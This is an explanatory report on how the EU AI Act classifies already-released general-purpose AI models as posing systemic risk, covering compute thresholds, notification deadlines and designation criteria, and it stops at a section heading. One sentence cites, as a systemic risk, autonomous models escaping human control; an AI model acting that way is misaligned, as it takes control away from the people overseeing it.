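# Retroactive designation of already-released general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act

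## When does a general-purpose AI model count as posing systemic risk?

Chapter V of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and meet certain conditions. Providers of models "with systemic risk" cannot use that exemption, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model can enter this stricter class after its release.

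Suppose a company releases a text-generating model in the EU in October 2025. It estimates that training took 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which developers count training computation). Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk, so the company treats its model as ordinary. A year later, an engineer might discover that the estimate left out the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, and that the true total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then have been in the systemic-risk class all along. Alternatively, the estimate might be right, but thousands of European businesses now run the model inside their software, and the European Commission concludes that its impact matches that of the most advanced models. In that case, the model enters the class only when the Commission designates it.

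### Models, providers and the market

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many downstream systems or applications. The European Commission explains in its AI Act Service Desk's questions and answers that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, a chat assistant on a phone is a system, and Chapter V applies to the model that produces its answers.

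The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) supply one. Their indicative criterion is that the model was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation. The one-billion figure comes from recital 98 of the Act, where the legislators treated it as a sign of generality.

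The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for whether a model is general-purpose, so it allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it.

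The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the Guidelines and helps settle whether a model is general-purpose at all. The 10^25 FLOP figure in the opening example is a hundred times larger, comes from the Act itself, and concerns systemic risk.

The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge (Article 3(3)). A company that commissions a model from a contractor and then releases it is therefore the provider. Hosting someone else's model in an online repository does not make the host a provider. A provider can be based anywhere, as long as it places the model on the Union market. Another company that heavily modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training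 computation.

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free (Article 3(9) and (10)). In the Guidelines, the European Commission gives examples such as supplying it through an application programming interface, a public download, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. Using the model in an internal process can also count if that process is essential for a service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. Since only the first supply matters, a model has one date of placing on the market. For the invented company, that date is in October 2025 and does not change as long as the model remains the same model.

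### One model over its whole lifecycle

Developers usually modify a model after release by training it further, compressing it, or merging its weights with those of another model. The Act does not define when such changes produce a new model. Recitals 114 and 115 call for measures along the model's entire lifecycle but do not specify where a lifecycle starts and ends.

The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly in paragraph 23 of the Guidelines. The lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. It includes all later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf, both before and after release. An update is therefore a later stage of the existing model, even if it has a new version number.

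This reading matters for late classification because a provider cannot treat this year's update to last year's model as a new model to be assessed separately. The Commission also expects a provider whose estimate came out below 10^25 FLOP to keep tracking the model's computation throughout its lifecycle, so that it knows if the model later crosses the threshold. By the same reasoning, a new large pre-training run produces a new model, with a new date of placing on the market. All of this is the Commission's interpretation, and no court has ruled on it. A provider could argue that a sufficiently modified model is a different one, and the Commission accepts something similar when another company makes the modifications.

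### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on a model. The market impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, takes its examples from recital 110: models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that escape human control.

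Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it equals or outperforms the most advanced models, judged by the capabilities recorded in them. The European Commission states in the Guidelines that this level is not fixed, and it expects the level to change as capabilities increase.

A released model that nobody works on stays the same while the most advanced models improve, so it will not reach the frontier just because time passes. If anything, a late case for designation based purely on capabilities gets harder to make with each new generation of models. But the model itself can change if the provider keeps training it, and its role in the economy can change if more people and businesses come to depend on it. Sometimes the only change is in what people know, as with the miscounted model.

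### The two routes of Article 51

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions, one about its capabilities and one about a decision. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the article's text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

The capability route, Article 51(1)(a), covers models with high-impact capabilities, which assessors are to judge with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks. Because such judgements are difficult, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In its questions and answers of early 2025, the European Commission cited Epoch AI in putting the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. A provider can submit arguments to rebut the presumption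 when it notifies the Commission of the model.

Point (a) does not mention computation, so on its wording a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could also have high-impact capabilities and fall into the class. This becomes more likely as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to respond where necessary by amending the thresholds or adding benchmarks. It uses delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of 27 July 2026.

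Under the decision route in Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those under point (a), taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of users. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says the Act needs this route because a model below the threshold may still pose systemic risk through its reach, its scalability, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. It adds in its Service Desk answers that the level of autonomy or tool use can determine whether a model inside an AI agent counts as posing systemic risk.

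Under the capability route, a model is classified automatically by law from the moment it meets the condition, even if nobody has noticed. Under the decision route, it is classified only once the Commission decides. So the company that miscounted has been the provider of a systemic-risk model since the model met the condition, unless it can rebut the presumption, and it may have been in breach for a year without knowing. The company with the popular model had no systemic-risk duties to breach during that year.

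Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), the European Commission may designate a model that its provider should have notified but did not. Such a model has already met the capability condition, so the designation confirms a status the model already had. This kind of designation still resembles the decision route, and the Commission discusses both under the heading "Designation" in its Guidelines.

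Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, but Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model based on equivalent impact. A provider whose model was designated mainly for its reach could argue that a widely used model with middling capabilities does not pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission's best reply is that Article 51(1)(b) says "capabilities or an impact", and "or an impact" would be redundant if high-impact capabilities were always necessary. The Commission's reading seems stronger, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

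### Who decides, and whose interpretation counts

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it does so through its AI Office, which supervises them. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model but cannot classify it. The AI Office has begun to use its formal powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

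Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines acknowledges. The Guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement. A provider that departs from them should therefore expect a dispute with the Commission, even if it might win in court.

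The Commission can also amend or withdraw the Guidelines. At least one passage is already out of date. It describes a power under Article 56(6) to give a code of practice general validity across the Union, but the legislators removed that power in July 2026.

### The dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed many dates in the AI Act, but not the four relevant here.

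| Date | What happens | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Article 113 |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers start to apply, and the Commission can take decisions under Article 52, including designations | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers start to apply, including fines | Article 113, general date of application |
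| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply | Article 111(3) |

The gap between the 2025 and 2026 dates comes from Article 113, which the compilation *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in its amended form. Point (b) brings Chapter V forward to 2 August 2025 but leaves out Article 101, on fines for model providers, and Chapter IX, which contains the powers to request information, evaluate models and demand corrective measures. Those provisions therefore did not apply until the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. In the Guidelines, the European Commission says the duties were binding during that year, even though it could not yet enforce them.

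The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the rules on classification, notification and designation remain as adopted in 2024. It replaced paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added a paragraph 4, but left paragraph 3, which covers older models, unchanged. Its best-known postponements concern high-risk AI *systems*, whose main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

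## When must a provider notify the Commission about a model it has already released?

A provider must notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Article 52(1) requires the notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The text, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, does not distinguish between models in training and models already in use. Providers do not have to notify the Commission about models that it classifies as posing systemic risk by its own decision under Article 51(1)(b).

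### When the two weeks start

For a planned training run, the provider usually knows in advance that its model will meet the condition. According to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers plan their training runs and reserve computing capacity beforehand, so they can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to estimate the total computation before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before the model is ready for release. If the estimate is lower, they should keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if it reaches or will reach the threshold. Most late notifications would come from this monitoring.

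The Guidelines call for less certainty before notification than the Act does. Article 52(1) refers to what is "known", whereas under the Guidelines the Commission may expect notice as soon as a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement. A company that has planned an update but not committed computing capacity to it could argue that it does not yet know whether the model will meet the requirement.

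Knowledge matters only for a condition that the model *will* meet. Once the model has met it, the two weeks run from that event, on the wording of Article 52(1), whether or not anyone noticed. The company in the opening example, which discovered its miscount a year after release, therefore cannot count the two weeks from its discovery. If training crossed the threshold before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notice by 16 August 2025. If training crossed it later, the deadline was two weeks after the crossing. The Act makes no exception for a provider that did not know, though the company can argue that nobody can report what they do not know. It should notify as soon as it discovers the error, because "without delay" still applies and two weeks is only the outer limit.

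### Counting the computation

The threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for training. In the annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what does and does not count.

| Computation spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
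| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the developers something | No |
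| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

A developer can easily undercount the computation used to generate synthetic data, because discarded samples count if they helped to select data that went into the model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count a failed data-generation experiment whose results it discards without using them to select training data.

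Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger parent model. When adding up the distilled model's training computation, the developer excludes the computation used to train the parent but must include what the parent used to generate the training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. A distilled model can therefore have much of the ability of a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own total is far below 10^25 FLOP. By contrast, when a developer merges models, the computation used to produce their weights counts in full.

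The exclusion for distillation is not fully consistent with the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle. Paragraph 23 of the Guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model, the Commission may therefore regard the smaller version as a stage of the original. In that case, a low count for the smaller version would not take it out of the systemic-risk class.

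Providers can choose how to estimate the total. The European Commission describes two common methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the average share of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a one-billion-parameter language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same speed and utilisation, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

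The architecture-based method counts the operations in the model itself. A neural network trains through repeated full passes, each consisting of a forward pass that produces a prediction and a backward pass that works out how to adjust the parameters. The developer multiplies the number of full passes by the number of operations in each. For large, dense language models of the transformer type, there is a shortcut:

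C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The factor of 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token, so using its full parameter count in the formula would overestimate its training compute.

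All operations count equally at any numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the total. The Commission accepts an estimate of the total that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider should document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

### A model that crosses the threshold after release

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company releases the model in the EU in January 2026 and later trains it further in two rounds.

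| Stage | Added (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) | Range with a 30% error (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, January 2026 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 to 9.4 |
| First update, May 2026 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 6.5 to 12.1 |
| Second update, October 2026 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 13.4 |

The threshold is 10 in these units, so the model crosses it when 70% of the second update is done. If that round runs for 30 days from 1 October, the crossing happens on 22 October. But notice is due by 15 September, not 5 November (two weeks after the crossing), because the company approved the round and reserved the chips on 1 September and could have worked out then, by simple addition, that the total would reach 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company had committed to both updates together in April, the two weeks would have started then.

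Under paragraph 31 of the Guidelines, a provider should notify the Commission if its *estimated value* meets the threshold. The 30% error margin describes how accurate the estimate has to be, and a provider cannot subtract it from the result to postpone notification. The company may believe that the true total could be as low as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but it has to notify because its best estimate is 1.03 × 10^25.

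The margin of error is a bigger problem after the first update, when the best estimate is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that level the Commission asks only for close monitoring, but the true figure could be as high as 1.21 × 10^25, and Article 51(2) depends on the computation actually used. Even with the largest error the margin allows, a model is under the threshold if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and over it if its estimate is above about 1.43 × 10^25. Between those figures, an honest estimate can put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission has not explained how it would treat a provider whose careful estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 turns out to be too low, although it would be odd to accept the margin and then punish an error within it.

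That argument is much weaker for the company that miscounted in the opening example. Its true total was 50% above its estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it had left out an item that providers should include under the annex.

### Does training after release count?

The worked example assumes that updates after release add to the total, but a provider could use Recital 111 to argue that the count stops at release. As the European Commission quotes the recital in the annex, the cumulative computation includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On that reading, the model in the example would stay at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company would never have to notify on the basis of computation.

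This argument has some merit. The legislators could have left those three words out, and recitals help courts interpret the articles. Recital 112 is also referring to the original training run when it explains that providers can predict their total compute. And since failure to notify can lead to a fine, a provider could ask the Court to resolve doubts in its favour.

However, the limit appears only in a recital. Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative computation used for the model's training, without an end date, and a recital cannot narrow an article on its own. The recital also uses the word "includes", so its list may not be complete. Its wording could also cover updates, because a developer trains each new version before deploying it. On this reading, "prior to deployment" distinguishes training from the computation a deployed model uses to answer questions.

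The provider's reading would also make the threshold easy to avoid. A developer could release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and continue training it the next day without the added compute counting toward the 10^25 threshold. This makes the Commission's position in the Guidelines, that providers must monitor total compute throughout the model's lifecycle, seem more convincing. But the Commission quotes the recital without explaining how "prior to deployment" fits with its own rule, and a provider challenging the rule in court would probably raise this first.

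### If the threshold itself changes

A released model could also meet the condition without any new training if the Commission changed the test, which Article 51(3) allows it to do by delegated act. For example, if the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model in the worked example would have been above it since release. Its provider would have to notify the Commission no later than two weeks after the change took effect. A new benchmark could have the same result for a model that already scores highly on it. Because the Parliament and the Council have time to object before a delegated act enters into force, providers would know about the change in advance, and the Commission could argue that they knew early that their models would meet the new test.

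As far as public reporting shows, the Commission had neither adopted nor formally proposed such an act by early December 2026. The debate has mostly been about raising the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, published by the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025.

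The review then moved slowly. In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission listed the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but "de-prioritised" systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

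Raising the threshold would remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities for models whose training computation falls between the old and new figures. Those models could still be classified as posing systemic risk, because a model with high-impact capabilities meets Article 51(1)(a) regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Article 52 does not set out a procedure for withdrawing a notification when the threshold rises, so a delegated act raising it would ideally include transitional rules.

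### When another company modifies the model

Other companies often train a released model further. The compute they use does not count toward the original provider's total unless they are acting on its behalf. But a company whose modification passes the European Commission's indicative one-third test becomes the provider of the modified model, and may have to notify the Commission itself.

If the original was a systemic-risk model and the modification passes this test, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission. Most such modified models would meet the ordinary threshold anyway, because the computation used to train the original counts towards the new total. The separate presumption matters when the original was classified as a systemic-risk model despite being trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, for example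 because the Commission designated it. The presumption then has a weaker legal basis, because the only presumption in Article 51 is based on computation.

If a company modifying a model does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original took, it can use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's 2025 consultation used a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk duties. The final threshold depends on the size of the original, so that adding the same amount of data has roughly the same legal effect for large and small models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet it.

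The one-third test leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company modifies it using 2.2 × 10^24 more. The modified model's total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, but the modification used only 27.5% as much compute as the original. Under the indicative test, the second company is not a provider, and the first company's own model is still at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither has to notify. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only indicative, and that what matters is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

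Many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's interface without holding its weights, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor. The original provider could therefore be responsible for training that its customers requested.

### Can test results alone trigger the duty?

Suppose a company releases a distilled model in March 2026 with a total training compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. In September, an independent laboratory finds that the model matches the most advanced models on a wide range of tests. The company has not trained the model further since its release.

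Under the wording of the Act, the company should notify the Commission. Article 52(1) refers to the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is about capabilities and does not mention computation. If the legislators had wanted computation to be the sole trigger, they could have referred to the presumption in Article 51(2) instead. The non-binding summary above the article on the European Commission's Service Desk supports this wider reading, because it describes the trigger as "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities".

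The Guidelines, however, support a narrower reading. In footnotes 6 and 7, the European Commission recognises only two triggers for notification until a delegated act adds others: crossing the computation threshold, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities to the extent described above. The Commission's FAQ also links notification to the computation threshold alone. Recital 112 gives this reading some support, since it refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption". But it also calls the deadline "especially relevant" for the computation threshold, which suggests that the legislators had other requirements in mind as well.

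The narrower reading is much easier to apply, because a two-week deadline needs a clear starting point and a running total provides one. A starting point based on capabilities will stay unclear until the Commission specifies which tests count, what score is high enough and which models are the most advanced. The distilled model presumably had the same abilities in March as in September, and competing models were probably weaker then. Under the wider reading, its provider may have missed the deadline months before anyone ran the tests.

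The narrower reading also has an awkward result. A model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as posing systemic risk. If the distilled model has those capabilities, the company would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks under Article 55, but would not have to tell the Commission that the model exists. It is hard to see why the legislators would have wanted that.

The wider reading fits the Act better, but the narrower one currently matters more in practice. The Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines, so it would struggle to justify fining a provider for relying on their footnotes. That protection ends if the Commission adds benchmarks or revises the Guidelines, and the Guidelines do not bind the Court. A company with strong test results would be sensible to contact the AI Office even if it does not send a formal notification. The Commission can designate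 the model on its own initiative either way. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and the disagreement over test results is an example.

### What the provider sends

A notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For the computation threshold, the European Commission asks for an estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The company in the worked example would report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This rounded figure appears to equal the threshold, which a model must *exceed*, so the company would do well to include the unrounded estimate in its description.

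According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the provider or its authorised representative submits the documents through EU SEND, a secure exchange platform. Late notifications after release also go through EU SEND.

### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in its notification that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk because, exceptionally and due to its specific characteristics, it does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition that triggers notification. The provider bears the burden of proof, and Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. In paragraph 37 of the Guidelines, the Commission adds that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that does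 not appear in Article 52.

The most promising approach is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission expects information about the capabilities the model has or is expected to reach, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on how performance grows with scale. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it is likely to use and the amount of text it can process at once. The provider of a released model has an advantage because it can submit actual results instead of relying only on forecasts, as a provider that notifies before training must.

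Late notifications may have another advantage for providers. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models *at the time of notification*, and it also considers how far the model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model that was released in January 2026 and crosses the threshold by 3% that autumn could be well behind the leading models by then. The same comparison would seem to help a provider that notifies a year later than it should have, because its model will have fallen further behind. The Guidelines do not address that case, and the Commission may be reluctant to let a provider benefit from its own delay.

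Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission leaves this possibility open but gives no example of an argument that would succeed. It says a provider cannot rely on safeguards it has introduced or plans to introduce, such as a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. In the Commission's view, the underlying risk remains, and the provider must continue to assess and reduce it. If safeguards were enough to take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The provider can still use the safeguards to show that it complies with that article.

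Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's extra duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end only when the provider learns of the decision.

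An acceptance can also end. Under paragraph 42 of the Guidelines, the decision will require the provider to notify again if the facts behind it change substantially or are going to, or if it emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the company in the worked example persuaded the Commission that its model was mediocre, and a third update then made the model much better at programming, the company would probably have to notify again. The Commission could then reverse its decision and classify the model as posing systemic risk. Even if the facts behind the decision stay the same, the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII, for instance because many more businesses have come to rely on it.

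## On what evidence can the Commission designate a model that was never notified?

The Commission can designate a model even if its provider never had a duty to report it. Under Article 52(4), it must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. The opening criteria concern how the developer built the model (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*), and the later ones concern what the model can do and how many people use it (summarised by the Austrian regulator RTR).

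| Point | What the Commission considers | Can it change if nobody retrains the model? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | No |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | No |
| (c) | Training computation, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use | No, but a better estimate can replace an old one |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Rarely, for example if the provider switches on a feature it had held back |
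| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Yes |
| (f) | Reach in the internal market | Yes |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Yes |

The legislators wanted the Commission to make an "overall assessment" of the criteria, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page. They did not assign weights to the criteria, and only point (f) contains a number. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act.

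### How the developer built the model

Parameters, data and computation are indirect evidence of ability. They are most useful before release, when nobody can test the finished model. For a model already in use, they mainly help the Commission interpret test results. If a small model trained on little data gets very high scores, it may have been trained on a stronger model's outputs or on the test questions.

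The size of the data set is especially hard to interpret. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that data is a far less reliable indicator than computation because performance depends on the data's quality, not its volume. Point (b) mentions quality, but the Act gives no unit for measuring it.

A total just below 10^25 FLOP would support designation but would not be enough on its own. The company in the opening example is in this position if its estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP was right. The Commission can usually get the figures from the technical documentation that providers must keep. Providers of qualifying open-source models do not have to keep it, so the Commission may have to work from estimates of training cost, time or energy use instead.

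A model's types of input and output help show which risks are plausible. A model that can read and write biological sequences raises different concerns from one that generates pictures. Point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, so the Commission should compare an image generator with the best image generators, not the best language models.

### What the model can do

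Under point (e), the Commission can use results from benchmarks (standardised tests) and other evaluations. It should consider how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use.

Much of this can change after release. If the provider connects its model to a web browser and a program that runs code, a model that could only describe how to test a website for security flaws can then carry out the test, even though its parameters stay the same. Customers can also connect the model to such tools through their own software, without the provider doing anything.

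Knowledge about the model can change as well. Recital 111 notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Users try things the developer did not think of, and researchers find better ways to prompt the model.

### Who uses it

Under point (f) of Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the Union have access to it. It is enough that the model "has been made available" to these businesses, even if they have never used it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, uses the same number, but it counts business users who were active during the year and also requires 45 million monthly end users.

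This wording could make the threshold very easy to meet. If a cloud service with 15,000 European business customers adds the company's model to its catalogue, the model arguably passes the 10,000 threshold that day, even if most customers never open it. The Act does not define "registered business user", so the company could reply that the term covers only businesses that registered for this particular model.

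However, the presumption may not apply to a popular model that anyone can download without registering. The Commission could still try to prove the model's reach with other evidence, but download counts are weak evidence of how many businesses keep using a model or which version they use.

Point (g) has no threshold and, unlike point (f), is not limited to the Union. It is also unclear how to count people who use a model through another company's app. One business customer might run an app with two million users, none of whom has an account with the model's provider. Counting only the provider's accounts would greatly understate the model's reach, but adding up the users of every app would count many people more than once.

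Passing 10,000 business users does not trigger a duty to notify. The presumption based on this threshold is also narrower than the one based on computation, because it concerns only one of the criteria that the Commission must weigh.

### Equivalent to what?

The European Commission can designate a model under Article 51(1)(b) if the model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The drafting is awkward because point (a) sets out capabilities but no impact. Recital 111 helps a little, since it compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold". On that basis, a model has an equivalent impact if its importance to the Union market, or the harm it could cause people in the Union, is about as great as that of a typical model above the compute threshold.

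Equivalent *capabilities* are also hard to define. A model that matches the most advanced ones already has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the class under point (a), without a Commission decision. For the phrase to add anything, it probably has to cover models that are comparable but not a full match. For example, a model might trail the leaders on general tests but equal them once it has tools, or in a dangerous field such as virology.

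The decision route also lets the Commission rely on test results now, under point (e) of Annex XIII, while the tests for point (a) still await a delegated act.

Under paragraph 38 of the European Commission's Guidelines, the level of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, so whether a model counts as equivalent depends on when the Commission makes the comparison.

### Can reach alone justify designation?

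Suppose that by 2028 the company's model is far behind the frontier, but 40,000 European businesses still use it because replacing it would be expensive. The Commission could then designate the model only on the basis of its impact.

Recital 111 supports the Commission because it treats a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. In its questions and answers of early 2025, the Commission likewise distinguished very capable models from models that have a significant impact on the market for other reasons.

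The provider could again rely on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and add that the same sentence of recital 111 begins from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It could also quote paragraph 34 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission lets a model above the compute threshold leave the class if it lacks high-impact capabilities. If that reasoning works for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is hard to see why it would fail for a weaker model with more customers. The Commission would answer that it expressly reserves the right to designate a model under Annex XIII even after accepting such arguments.

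There are good reasons to care about how widely a mediocre model is used. Slanted answers about elections or wrong answers about medicines may have little effect in one conversation but a large effect across millions. A flaw in the model could also disrupt thousands of businesses at once. These harms are likely to be less severe than a biological attack, but they do not require a frontier model. Older models can also remain dangerous after better ones are released. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028, although society may have adapted by then.

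Reach can probably be the main ground for a designation, but a user count alone is unlikely to be enough. The presumption in point (f) covers only market impact, the Commission must also consider the other criteria, and a risk is systemic only if it can spread at scale across the value chain. If 10,000 business users were sufficient, many modest models would fall into a class that the legislators designed mainly for frontier models. The Commission would have a much stronger case against a widely used model that was once close to the frontier if it could also point to a specific large-scale harm.

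### Models that the compute threshold misses

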